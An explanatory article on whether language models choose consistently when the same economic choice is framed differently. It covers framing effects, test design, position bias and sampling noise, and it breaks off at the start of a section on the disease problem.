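# Whether language models choose consistently when the same economic choice is described differently

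## When do two descriptions present the same economic choice?

Two descriptions of a choice are economically equivalent when they offer the same people the same final outcomes with the same probabilities. Description invariance requires that choices stay the same across equivalent descriptions. Economists treat this as a minimum condition of rational choice, but psychologists have documented since the 1970s that people often fail it. Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, partly because banks and other firms have begun to use them in financial advice and risk assessment.

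A standard example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published it in 1979. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, later put it to language models. It consists of two questions:

- A person has received 1,000 on top of whatever they own. They choose between a further 500 for sure and an even chance of winning a further 1,000 or nothing.
- A person has received 2,000 on top of whatever they own. They choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing.

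Most people take the sure 500 when the question is about gains and gamble when it is about losses, yet the final amounts are identical. The sure option leaves 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 in the gains version and 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 in the losses version. In both versions, the gamble leaves 1,000 or 2,000 with equal chance. Only the frame, or the way the choice is described, differs. When a change of frame alone changes what people choose, psychologists call this a framing effect.

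### What expected utility theory presupposes

A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, and a sure payment counts as a lottery with one outcome. A lottery's expected value is the sum of each amount multiplied by its probability. Both options in the example have an expected value of 1,500, so expected value alone gives no reason to prefer either.

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from a few principles of rational choice in the 1940s, allows for attitudes to risk. It assigns a utility u(x) to each final amount x and ranks lotteries by the sum of p × u(x) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each. If every extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, the chooser is risk averse and prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. For example, if the utility function is the square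 root and other wealth is ignored, the sure 1,500 has a utility of about 38.7, while the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √1,000 + ½ × √2,000, or about 38.2. This chooser takes the sure option in the question about gains and must also take it in the question about losses, because the formula uses the same three final amounts in both.

A chooser whose utility rises ever more steeply with money would gamble in both questions, which is just as consistent. Invariance rules out switching between the sure option and the gamble, but it doesn't require any particular attitude to risk. Some published scoring mixes consistency with risk attitude. Bini and colleagues count the sure option in both questions as the rational response and classify gambling in both as "other", although that also satisfies description invariance. The example has another weakness as a test, because someone who cares only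 about expected value is indifferent between the two options and could choose differently in each question without being inconsistent.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 review of their work, lists four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory. Cancellation means ignoring any state of the world in which the options give the same result. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Dominance means never choosing an option that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. Invariance means that preferences do not depend on how the options are described. Theorists who wanted to accommodate real behaviour gave up cancellation, and some gave up transitivity, but they kept dominance and invariance.

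Invariance rarely appears among the formal axioms. Tversky and Kahneman explain that theorists assume it tacitly in how they define an option. The theory takes amounts and probabilities as its inputs, so the wording is excluded before anyone applies the formula. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1981) uses a term from logic for the same idea. He calls rational choice "extensional", meaning that it depends on the set of available options and not on how that set is described.

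People seem to think about gains and losses rather than final wealth. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) gives the theory's version of a 20-dollar bet on a coin toss as a choice between current wealth W and an even chance of W + 20 or W − 20. Hardly anyone thinks of a small bet that way. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's descriptive account, people instead judge gains and losses from a reference point, and are usually cautious over gains and willing to gamble over losses. A smaller version of the opening example supports this. With a starting gift of 300, 72% of participants preferred a sure gain of 100 to an even chance of gaining 200 or nothing. With a starting gift of 500, 64% preferred an even chance of losing 200 or nothing to a sure loss of 100. Counting the gift, both questions offer 400 for sure or an even chance of 300 or 500. When Tversky and Kahneman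 varied initial wealth by 200 without changing the wording from gains to losses, choices hardly changed, so the reversal came from the shift in reference point.

### Why visible equivalence matters

Tversky and Kahneman's main claim is that people generally obey the rules of rational choice when they can easily see how the rules apply, and often break them when they can't. Their clearest evidence is a set of lotteries in which the colour of a randomly drawn marble decides the payoff in dollars.

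| Lottery | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: 0 | 6%: +45 | 1%: +30 | 1%: −15 | 2%: −15 |
| B | 90%: 0 | 6%: +45 | 1%: +45 | 1%: −10 | 2%: −15 |
| C | 90%: 0 | 6%: +45 | 1%: +30 | – | 3%: −15 |
| D | 90%: 0 | 7%: +45 | 1%: −10 | – | 2%: −15 |

Lottery B pays at least as much as A for every colour and more for green and blue, so it dominates A. All 88 people who saw this pair chose B. Lotteries C and D are A and B, respectively, with equal-payoff colours merged. The merging hides the dominance, since green now wins 30 in C and loses 10 in D. Of the 124 people who saw this pair, 58% chose C, the dominated option, even though the experimenters had announced that one participant in ten would play for real money.

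Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways a chooser could guarantee invariance. One is to convert every description into a standard form before judging it, such as a list of final amounts with their probabilities. The other is to rank options by expected value. A starting gift of 1,000 adds exactly 1,000 to the expected value of every option, so the ranking stays the same whether or not the chooser counts the gift. People don't reliably do either, and pointing out the equivalence doesn't always help. The disease problem describes the same public health programmes in terms of lives saved or lives lost. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed it with people who had answered the two versions inconsistently, many wanted to keep both answers and also to be consistent.

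A person or model that chooses differently under two descriptions is inconsistent only if the descriptions are equivalent. Researchers have used the word "framing" for pairs that are equivalent by arithmetic alone, pairs that are equivalent only under a further assumption, and pairs that are not equivalent.

### Strict equivalence

Two descriptions are strictly equivalent if a reader can turn one into the other using only the information in the text. The 1,000/2,000 example qualifies because both questions explicitly describe the starting gift as an addition to existing wealth. Two versions of a question that differ only in the order of their two options also qualify.

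Arrow's example is a household with 100 to spend on bread at 2 a loaf and wine at 5 a bottle. It can buy at most 50 loaves, or 20 bottles, or some mixture. If its income doubles to 200 and the prices double to 4 and 10, the limits are still 50 loaves or 20 bottles, so its purchases should not change.

People can fail to make even easier calculations. Arrow reports a study in which physicians chose between surgery and radiation therapy for certain cancers. One group saw survival rates and another saw death rates, where each death rate was 100% minus the corresponding survival rate. Of the physicians who saw survival rates, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who saw death rates.

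### Equivalence that rests on an assumption

Many pairs of descriptions are equivalent only under an assumption that the text may not state. A common one is that separate payoffs add up. Winning 30 in one game and losing 10 in another equals winning 20 if the same person keeps both results, but not if the results go to different departments of a firm. When payoffs are risky, the reader also needs to know how the draws are related. Two tickets that each offer a 50% chance of 10 amount to a 25% chance of 20, a 50% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of nothing if the draws are independent. If both tickets pay out on heads in the same coin toss, they amount to a 50% chance of 20 and a 50% chance of nothing. A question that tests for narrow bracketing, which is deciding each of several choices separately although only their combined outcome matters, therefore has to state whether the payoffs add up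 and how the draws are related.

Whether two payoff tables present the same choice also depends on their units. A positive affine transformation multiplies every number by the same positive constant, then adds a second constant to each. If the numbers are utilities, the ranking of the options stays the same, because each option's expected utility goes through the same transformation. If the numbers are money, the ranking may reasonably change. For example, for someone who owns 1,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, an even gamble is worth as much as holding the square root of the product of the two possible wealth levels.

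- Offered 4 for sure or an even chance of 10 or nothing, they compare 1,004 with √(1,010 × 1,000) ≈ 1,005, and gamble.
- Offered 4,000 for sure or an even chance of 10,000 or nothing, they compare 5,000 with √(11,000 × 1,000) ≈ 3,317, and take the sure amount.

Every payoff has grown by a factor of 1,000 and the choice has flipped, with one utility function throughout.

A lottery's stated probabilities and a history of its payoffs present the same choice only to someone who already knows the underlying probabilities. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares how 20 language models choose when they read one or the other. Its example is a 70% chance of 100 dollars and a history of the same lottery in which 100 dollars came up 15 times in 20, or 75% of the time. If the alternative is a sure 72 dollars, a chooser who maximises expected value should refuse the lottery when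 its 70% chance is stated, but could sensibly accept it after reading the history.

Two descriptions sometimes count as the same choice only under an assumption that ordinary people reject. The psychologist Deborah Frisch noted that researchers used "framing effect" strictly, for identical situations described in different words, and also loosely, for situations that differ in ways utility theory counts as irrelevant. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) had 31 students answer both versions of nine problems and then say whether the two versions deserved the same treatment. On the disease problem, 65% answered the versions differently, but only 10% thought they should. On a problem about playing tennis with a painful elbow, 77% gave different answers depending on whether they had already paid 300 dollars for a club membership, and most of the group defended the difference. Economic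 theory holds that money already spent should not affect the choice. The students disagreed with the theory rather than failing to see that the two descriptions matched. Frisch called such cases "pseudo" framing effects.

### Reflection and added information

Reflection turns every gain in a choice into a loss of the same size. This changes the outcomes, although it looks like a change from gain wording to loss wording. *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects* (Fagley, 1993) corrected a published article that had mixed up the labels "reflection" and "framing". One of the lottery pairs from Ge and colleagues shows the difference. Its gain version offers 3,500 for sure or an 80% chance of 5,000.

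| Version | Starting gift | Sure option | Gamble | Final amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 0 | gain 3,500 | 80% chance to gain 5,000 | 3,500; or 5,000 (80%) and 0 (20%) |
| Reframed as losses | 5,000 | lose 1,500 | 20% chance to lose 5,000 | 3,500; or 5,000 (80%) and 0 (20%) |
| Reflected | 0 | lose 3,500 | 80% chance to lose 5,000 | −3,500; or −5,000 (80%) and 0 (20%) |

Ge and colleagues call their comparison "gain/loss framing", but their loss version is a reflection that turns each gain into an equal loss, with no starting gift to compensate. They score "frame consistency" as 1 minus the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|, where p is the share of repeated queries in which a model picks a given option. A model therefore scores 1 if it reverses its choice when the signs flip. A chooser who maximises expected value would do this, taking the gamble for gains (an expected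 4,000 rather than a sure 3,500) and the sure loss for losses (−3,500 rather than an expected −4,000).

The score does not suit a cautious chooser. Someone risk averse enough to prefer the sure gain of 3,500 should also prefer the sure loss of 3,500, which is smaller on average than the risky loss and carries no risk. This person obeys expected utility theory in both questions, yet scores zero on the pair. The typical human pattern that prospect theory describes, a sure gain and a risky loss, earns full marks. The design of the score may partly explain why people came out as much less sensitive to gain/loss framing than some of the models, which surprised Ge and colleagues. Their result is evidence about how models treat losses, but it cannot show whether models violate description invariance.

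A new description may also add a new fact. "You receive 50" and "you receive 50 from a pot of 200, and another player receives the rest" give the reader the same amount, but only the longer version reveals that somebody else gets 150. A reader who cares about fairness may accept 50 in the first case and refuse it in the second. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), research on language models tends not to separate framing from persuasion and changes of fact.

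Researchers disagree about how far this objection applies. In their review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) regard framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. A doctor who mentions the 90 patients in 100 who survive, and not the 10 who die, may be hinting that 90 is a good result. This argument is strong for conversation, where listeners reasonably wonder why a speaker chose certain words, but weaker for a test question that states every amount and probability, because little remains to infer. Choices between the marble lotteries are hard to explain this way at all, since C is worse than D on any reading.

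### How a language model produces a choice

A researcher sends a model a prompt containing the options and instructions for answering. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The same prompt can therefore produce "A" on one call and "B" on the next. Bini and colleagues treat each call as a separate participant and collect 100 responses to each question from each model.

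For a model, description invariance means that the probability of choosing an option stays the same across descriptions. Suppose a model takes the sure option 70% of the time under each of two descriptions. If a researcher asks once under each description, the two choices will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even though there is no framing effect.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Raising it brings the tokens' probabilities closer together, and at zero the model always gives the most likely token. When there are two options and the answer is a single token, a temperature of T divides the log-odds (the logarithm of one choice's probability divided by the other's) by T. If a model's log-odds for the sure option are 1 under gain wording and 0.5 under loss wording, then at temperature 1 it takes the sure option 73% and 62% of the time, a gap of 11 points.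 At temperature 0.5 it does so 88% and 73% of the time, a gap of 15 points. At zero it takes the sure option every time under both wordings, so its choices show no effect even though the wording still shifts its probabilities. Bini and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 in their main analysis and Ge and colleagues used 1, so the percentage-point gaps in the two studies are not directly comparable.

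A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, while a conversational model answers without doing so. The intermediate text can affect the answer because every later token depends on it. Once a model has written out that 2,000 − 500 = 1,500, the final amount is part of its input, much as if someone had put the question in the standard form that Tversky and Kahneman describe.

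Ge and colleagues found a sharp division between reasoning and conversational models. The choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who maximises expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5. The study also swapped the order of the options, which leaves the choice strictly equivalent. This hardly affected the reasoning models, but conversational models showed strong position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list or its label. The study used only three basic pairs of lotteries and doesn't establish why the reasoning models were steady. A model that ranks options by expected value will give matching answers to two equivalent questions whenever the options' expected values differ, even if nothing in its reasoning identifies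 the questions as the same choice.

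## How is a test of consistent choice built, and what must it control for?

A test of description invariance compares how often a model picks an option under two equivalent descriptions. The answer can also change with the order of the options, their labels, random sampling, earlier messages in the conversation and the model's memorization of a famous experiment. To isolate the effect of the description, the tester has to hold each of these factors fixed or average it out.

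### Writing matched prompts

The simplest method is to fill in a template. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of models that advise on high-stakes decisions, uses sentences with gaps for an action, a good outcome and a probability P. The gain version gives a P% chance that the action will lead to the outcome, and the loss version gives a (100 − P)% chance that it will not. These two versions are equivalent because each implies the other. A neutral version gives a P% chance of "a positive outcome" without naming the outcome. Because this version leaves out information that the other two include, a different answer to it is weaker evidence of a framing effect.

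A set of scenarios also has to balance topics across gains and losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four scenarios that put something at risk, such as 600 lives or 600 hectares of land. A safe option keeps one third for certain, and a risky option keeps everything or nothing. In the original set, a disease outbreak and a reserve fund were described only as gains, and a storm and a wildfire only as losses. A difference between answers to gain and loss questions could then have come from the topics, since a model might be more cautious with lives than with municipal equipment. They therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario, for example replacing "200 people are saved for certain" with "400 people will die for certain". They also tested two paraphrases of each original, keeping the numbers and the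 gain or loss framing, to see how much the results depended on the exact wording.

Someone then has to check that the versions are equivalent. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for language models that grade other models' answers. The tool edits a prompt, and a separate model discards any edit that changes something relevant. Swapping the order of two answers needs no check, but changing an answer's length does need thought. In one audit, the tool left out length changes because the grading criteria rewarded depth.

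Some of the tool's edits should change the verdict in a known direction. Tests of economic choice also need such cases, because a model that always takes the sure option, whatever the amounts, would pass every test of invariance. Menus with a dominated option can reveal when a model ignores the numbers.

### Swapping order and labels

A model may favour option A because the letter A is a likely token in general, or because A comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these token-level bias and positional bias, and notes that moving an answer from slot to slot cannot separate them because each slot keeps its letter. Separating them requires varying letter and place independently, which takes four versions of a two-option prompt. Two versions are enough to cancel both biases, with each option appearing once as A in first place and once as B in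 second place. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, permuting the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text through a company's interface. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias.

The size of the position bias depends on the model and the question. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to each of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in all four slots in turn. When models answered directly and without worked examples, accuracy varied across slots by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2.

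Those questions have right answers, which limits how much the order can matter. Order can matter more when a model judges which of two things is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four model judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The judges picked the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50% of pairs, so the higher figure could come from a strong preference for one position or from randomness.

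Position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, according to a review of earlier work in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Many classic framing problems give both options the same expected value, so the order of the options can easily decide the answer of a model that chooses mainly by expected value.

### Separating a framing effect from sampling noise

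Suppose a model picks the safe option in 70 of 100 runs under one frame and 55 of 100 under the other. The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 2 to 28 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be trivial or very large.

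Some studies instead report how often the answer flips between frames. This flip rate needs a repetition baseline, which is how often the model's answers disagree when the prompt stays the same. Without that baseline, the flip rate can make a model look more sensitive to framing than it is. In this example, one answer from each frame disagree 0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 48% of the time. But two answers from the first frame already disagree 42% of the time, as calculated earlier, and two from the second frame disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time. These two rates average 45.75%, so changing the frame adds only 2.25 percentage points. The increase always equals the square of the difference between the two probabilities, which here is 0.15² = 0.0225.

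Hassell and colleagues report such a baseline. When they reordered the grading criteria, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in 15.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% when they repeated the same question. A model with a low baseline can still be sensitive to edits that preserve the meaning. On a different task, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed at most 0.4% of its verdicts on repetition but 14% to 16% after such edits.

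Repetition also cannot make up for a narrow choice of problems. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce only prediction noise. A thousand runs of the disease problem can measure its framing effect precisely, but they don't show the effect on other problems. Comparing the two frames within each problem before averaging helps by removing differences between problems. The tester should also report the result for each problem, because a 15-point shift towards safety on one problem and a 15-point shift away from it on another average to zero.

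A test needs a rule for interpreting a failure to find an effect. Chandramouli and Gernand used a 10-point threshold and three verdicts. A model is "swayed" if the gap is at least 10 points and its confidence interval excludes zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The model in the example counts as swayed. If it had chosen the safe option in 60 of 100 runs under both frames, the interval would run from about −14 to +14 points and the verdict would be inconclusive. With the same 60% rate under both frames, it would take about 185 runs per frame to reach a verdict of "within threshold".

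Refusals and unreadable answers can distort the comparison if they are more common under one frame. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments and found that only four reported the proportion of invalid answers. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran a classic experiment on group favouritism and found refusal rates ranging from 0% to 24% depending on the condition. Bose's software at first counted the refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

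### One conversation or two

Researchers who study people can show each participant both frames or only one. Showing both needs fewer participants, but the first answer may influence the second, an effect called carryover. Suppose 70% of people choose the safe option when they see the gain frame first, and 55% do when they see the loss frame first. Suppose also that people like to stay consistent, so 65% choose it in whichever frame comes second. Only the first answers then show the true gap of 15 points, because the second answers are the same in both frames. Pooling all the answers gives 67.5% for the gain frame and 60% for the loss frame, a gap of 7.5 points. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) derives the general rule that the gap in second answers is off by the whole difference in carryover between the two sequences, and the gap in pooled answers is off by half of it.

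Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by asking each question in a new conversation, with no stored memory of earlier ones, as Chandramouli and Gernand did for every run. Asking both frames in one conversation would be risky because *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that earlier turns influence a model's later answers. The influence was weaker when the topic changed, but two frames of one problem share a topic. Showing both frames together can still test whether a model recognises that they are equivalent, much as Frisch asked students whether two versions deserved the same treatment. However, it does not measure how the model would respond to either frame alone.

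Grouping questions can also change how rational a model appears. Wang, Yao and colleagues gave four models 25 budget problems and scored how consistent each set of answers was with maximising some utility function. Putting all 25 problems in one prompt, instead of asking them turn by turn, lowered the scores of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but made no significant difference to those of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Replacing open questions with lists of permitted answers also lowered the two small models' scores. In separate games about sharing and risk, the same change altered the answers of all four models in about half of the games. A test should therefore use the same answer format for both descriptions of a choice.

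### Problems the model may have memorised

The best-known framing problems appear in textbooks, papers and websites, so they are probably in the models' training data. A model that answers them consistently may have learned the right answers to those particular problems, and a model that changes its choice with the wording, as people often do, may be reproducing a published result.

Bose tested how naming the experiment in the prompt affects the choices of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The prompts used either the textbook disease problem or an invented problem with the same structure, and they either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. Without the name, the share of safe choices differed between frames by only about 2 percentage points on either problem. With the name, the gap was 62 points on the textbook problem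 and 79 points on the invented one. Recall of the published figures would have produced a larger effect on the textbook problem, so the model may instead have reproduced the result that framing experiments are expected to show. Bose tested one model on one pair of scenarios and did not try a wrong label, which would have shown whether the model was just following the name. Even so, a tester should keep the name out of the prompt.

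Editing a familiar problem can reverse the result. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. On the original framing problem, Jev selected the certain option in 100% of responses under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, but the probability it gave the gamble was about 34 points higher under loss wording. In an edited version, loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points, and Jev always selected the certain option. The edit changed the problem's content as well as its familiarity, so memory may not explain the reversal. These results show that testing a single problem, or looking only at selected answers, is not enough to establish that a model is consistent.

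### Reading internal scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also examined more than the selected answers. They tested twelve conversational models, seven open-weight and five proprietary, on choices between investment portfolios. A typical prompt offered one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures risk by how widely returns spread around their average. The model had to answer with a single token, A or B.

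A model derives each token's probability from an internal score called a logit. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of the two labels and the temperature is 1, then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = u(A) − u(B).

Economists have used the same formula for human choices since the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden developed it. In his model, each option has a utility plus a random shock, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. Economists have to infer people's utilities from many choices. Buchanan and Foster treated a language model's logits as its utilities, which they could read directly from the open-weight models. For the proprietary models, they mostly estimated probabilities from 20 to 50 answers per menu.

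The formulas match exactly, but they would also match if the model were choosing the next word of a recipe, so the match alone cannot show that the scores express preferences. The scores would also have to behave like utilities when the menus change, and Buchanan and Foster then tested whether they do.

One test offered two identical portfolios as A and B. A model without position bias should give each label the same probability. Their reflexivity index measures how close it comes:

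R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)].

An even split scores 1. A split of 90% to 10% scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a model that always picks the same label scores 0. Sampling also affects this index. With 20 answers per menu, an unbiased model would score about 0.82 on average, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

To remove position bias from the other tests, Buchanan and Foster presented each menu twice, with the portfolios swapped between the labels. They then took half the difference between the two log-odds gaps:

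corrected gap = ½ × (original gap − mirrored gap),

where each gap is the log-odds of A over B. Suppose portfolio X is A in the original and the gap is 2.0, so the model picks X 88% of the time. In the mirrored version, X is B and the gap is 1.0, so the model picks the other portfolio 73% of the time. The corrected gap is ½ × (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.5 in favour of X, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. Half the sum, 1.5, is the advantage that the model gives to whatever appears as A. Here the position effect is larger than the preference, so the model usually picks A in both versions.

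Averaging the percentages gives a different answer of 57.5%, because X wins 88% of the time as A and 27% of the time as B. Both calculations balance the order, but a framing effect measured in percentages can still look smaller in a model with strong position bias. Suppose a change of frame reverses this model's preference from 0.5 in favour of X to 0.5 against it. Without position bias, the share choosing X would fall by 24 points. With a bias of 1.5 and perfectly balanced orders, it would fall by only 15 points.

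### What the portfolio tests found

Buchanan and Foster found that the models always gave the higher corrected probability to the dominant portfolio, which had a higher return and lower risk, and nearly always ranked three portfolios transitively. The models did much worse on two tests that changed an economically irrelevant feature, as the table shows. A perfect score on each is 1.

| Model | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Dominated third option added | Response scale κ | Risk aversion β |
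|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
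| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

The test with a third option checks whether the odds of choosing A over B stay the same when the menu gains a portfolio C that is worse than both. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The score is 2 / (1 + exp|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds of A over B. A score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. A low score is not a violation of description invariance, because adding an option changes the choice itself and not just its description. The odds can also change this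 much without reversing the model's ranking of A and B.

Both scores depend on the absolute size of the log-odds as well as on consistency, so a model that responds weakly to everything can score well. The response scale κ measures how far one unit of utility moves the log-odds. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the smallest κ and the best score in both tests, while Gemma 4 has the largest κ and the worst third-option score. When Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models to different scales, the third-option score fell from 0.95 at κ = 1 to 0.50 at κ = 4. Scale explains only part of the differences, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0.802 with a κ above 1.

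To estimate attitudes to risk, they assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

All twelve models had a positive β, which means they were risk-averse. The estimates range from about 0.003 to 0.011, which is wide enough to change decisions. For example, a safer portfolio might have a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. Their utilities are 5 − 125β and 10 − 1,000β, so the riskier portfolio has the higher utility if β is below about 0.0057. By these estimates, eight of the models would choose the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral 3 would choose the safer one.

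The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected log-odds on menus the researchers had chosen to make the estimates precise. On randomly drawn menus it explained only 48% to 71%, although the estimates of β were similar. The formula usefully summarizes each model's attitude to risk, but it leaves out much of what drives individual choices.

### Is position bias between identical options harmless?

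Nearly all the models strongly favoured one label when the two portfolios were the same. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has "no economic consequence", since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. They are right about identical portfolios, but the same bias can determine which portfolio a model picks when the two differ.

In their own appendix, they counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same slot in the original and mirrored menus, choosing by position rather than content. This happened in none of the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio dominated the other, in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of pairs they had constructed to be nearly equal in utility. For Llama 3.1 (70B), the last figure was 59%.

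The identical-portfolio score predicts these effects poorly. Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on it, yet position decided only 4% of its choices between risk and return, the lowest share of any model in the group. Gemma 2 scored 0.797, and position decided 18% of its choices.

List position can have monetary value whenever a model chooses on someone else's behalf, even if the model values the options almost equally. Buchanan and Foster could still reply that a mistake between two such options does little harm. That is true by the model's own utility function, but the user's may be different. A model with a β of 0.0057 is indifferent between the cautious and the bold portfolio above, so the order of the list could determine its choice. For a user with a β of 0.001, the bold portfolio has a utility of 9.0 and the cautious one 4.9.

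### Different wording and longer answers

Buchanan and Foster repeated the tests on the open-weight models with two other prompts, one a terse list of the figures and the other a rewording in neutral synonyms. Because the portfolios and numbers were the same, this directly tested description invariance. The models still always favored the dominant portfolio. Gemma 4's estimated risk aversion hardly changed, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral 3's fell from 0.0114 with the original prompt to 0.0043 with either alternative. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 with the terse list, which is close to indifference to risk, and to 0.0058 with the neutral wording.

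Llama's β changes sixtyfold, but its choices would hardly change because the model responds so weakly to the figures. For the cautious and bold portfolios, the fitted formula gives Llama a 47% chance of choosing the bold one with the original prompt and 52% with the terse list. A test with 100 runs per wording could easily miss this five-point difference. The same calculation for Ministral 3 gives 38% and 53%, a much larger effect from a smaller change in β. Estimates of β are therefore hard to interpret without the response scale.

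Training can set both the risk attitude and the response to position. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), adjusting its parameters with further training, until the gap between its two scores matched the gap implied by a chosen β. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the trained models' estimates on new menus were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors each estimate is more than three standard errors from its target, although the differences are too small to matter economically.

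A model can have the intended risk attitude and still fail the consistency tests. A model trained with an earlier version of the method also reached the target of 0.0001, but scored only 0.61 on identical portfolios and 0.36 with a dominated third option. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for favouring a label and for changing the odds when a dominated option appeared, and the scores rose to 0.99 and 0.95. They report results with the alternative prompts only for the untuned models, so it is unclear whether the trained risk attitude would stay the same if the wording changed.

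All of these results concern single-token answers, which make the scores easy to interpret but are unnatural for some models. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. More importantly, people who delegate financial decisions usually let the model write out an analysis first. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, position bias became stronger in all four and switched direction in one. Estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two.

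Li and colleagues found the opposite on questions with right answers, where asking models to think step by step reduced position bias in most of them. Working through a problem can identify the correct answer, so the choice depends less on position. A choice between risk and return has no correct answer, so the reasoning may only justify the option the model already favours. Neither study tested that explanation. Models trained for extended reasoning may behave differently, since Ge and colleagues found that option order hardly affected them even in choices between lotteries.

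## Does wording outcomes as gains or losses change what models choose?

Wording outcomes as gains or losses changes the answers of most models that researchers have tested, often by a large margin. In some experiments, however, the two versions describe different choices. The best-known test of gain and loss wording is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981.

### The disease problem

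Participants read that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and that they must choose one of two programmes. Some participants saw the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and others saw them described as deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
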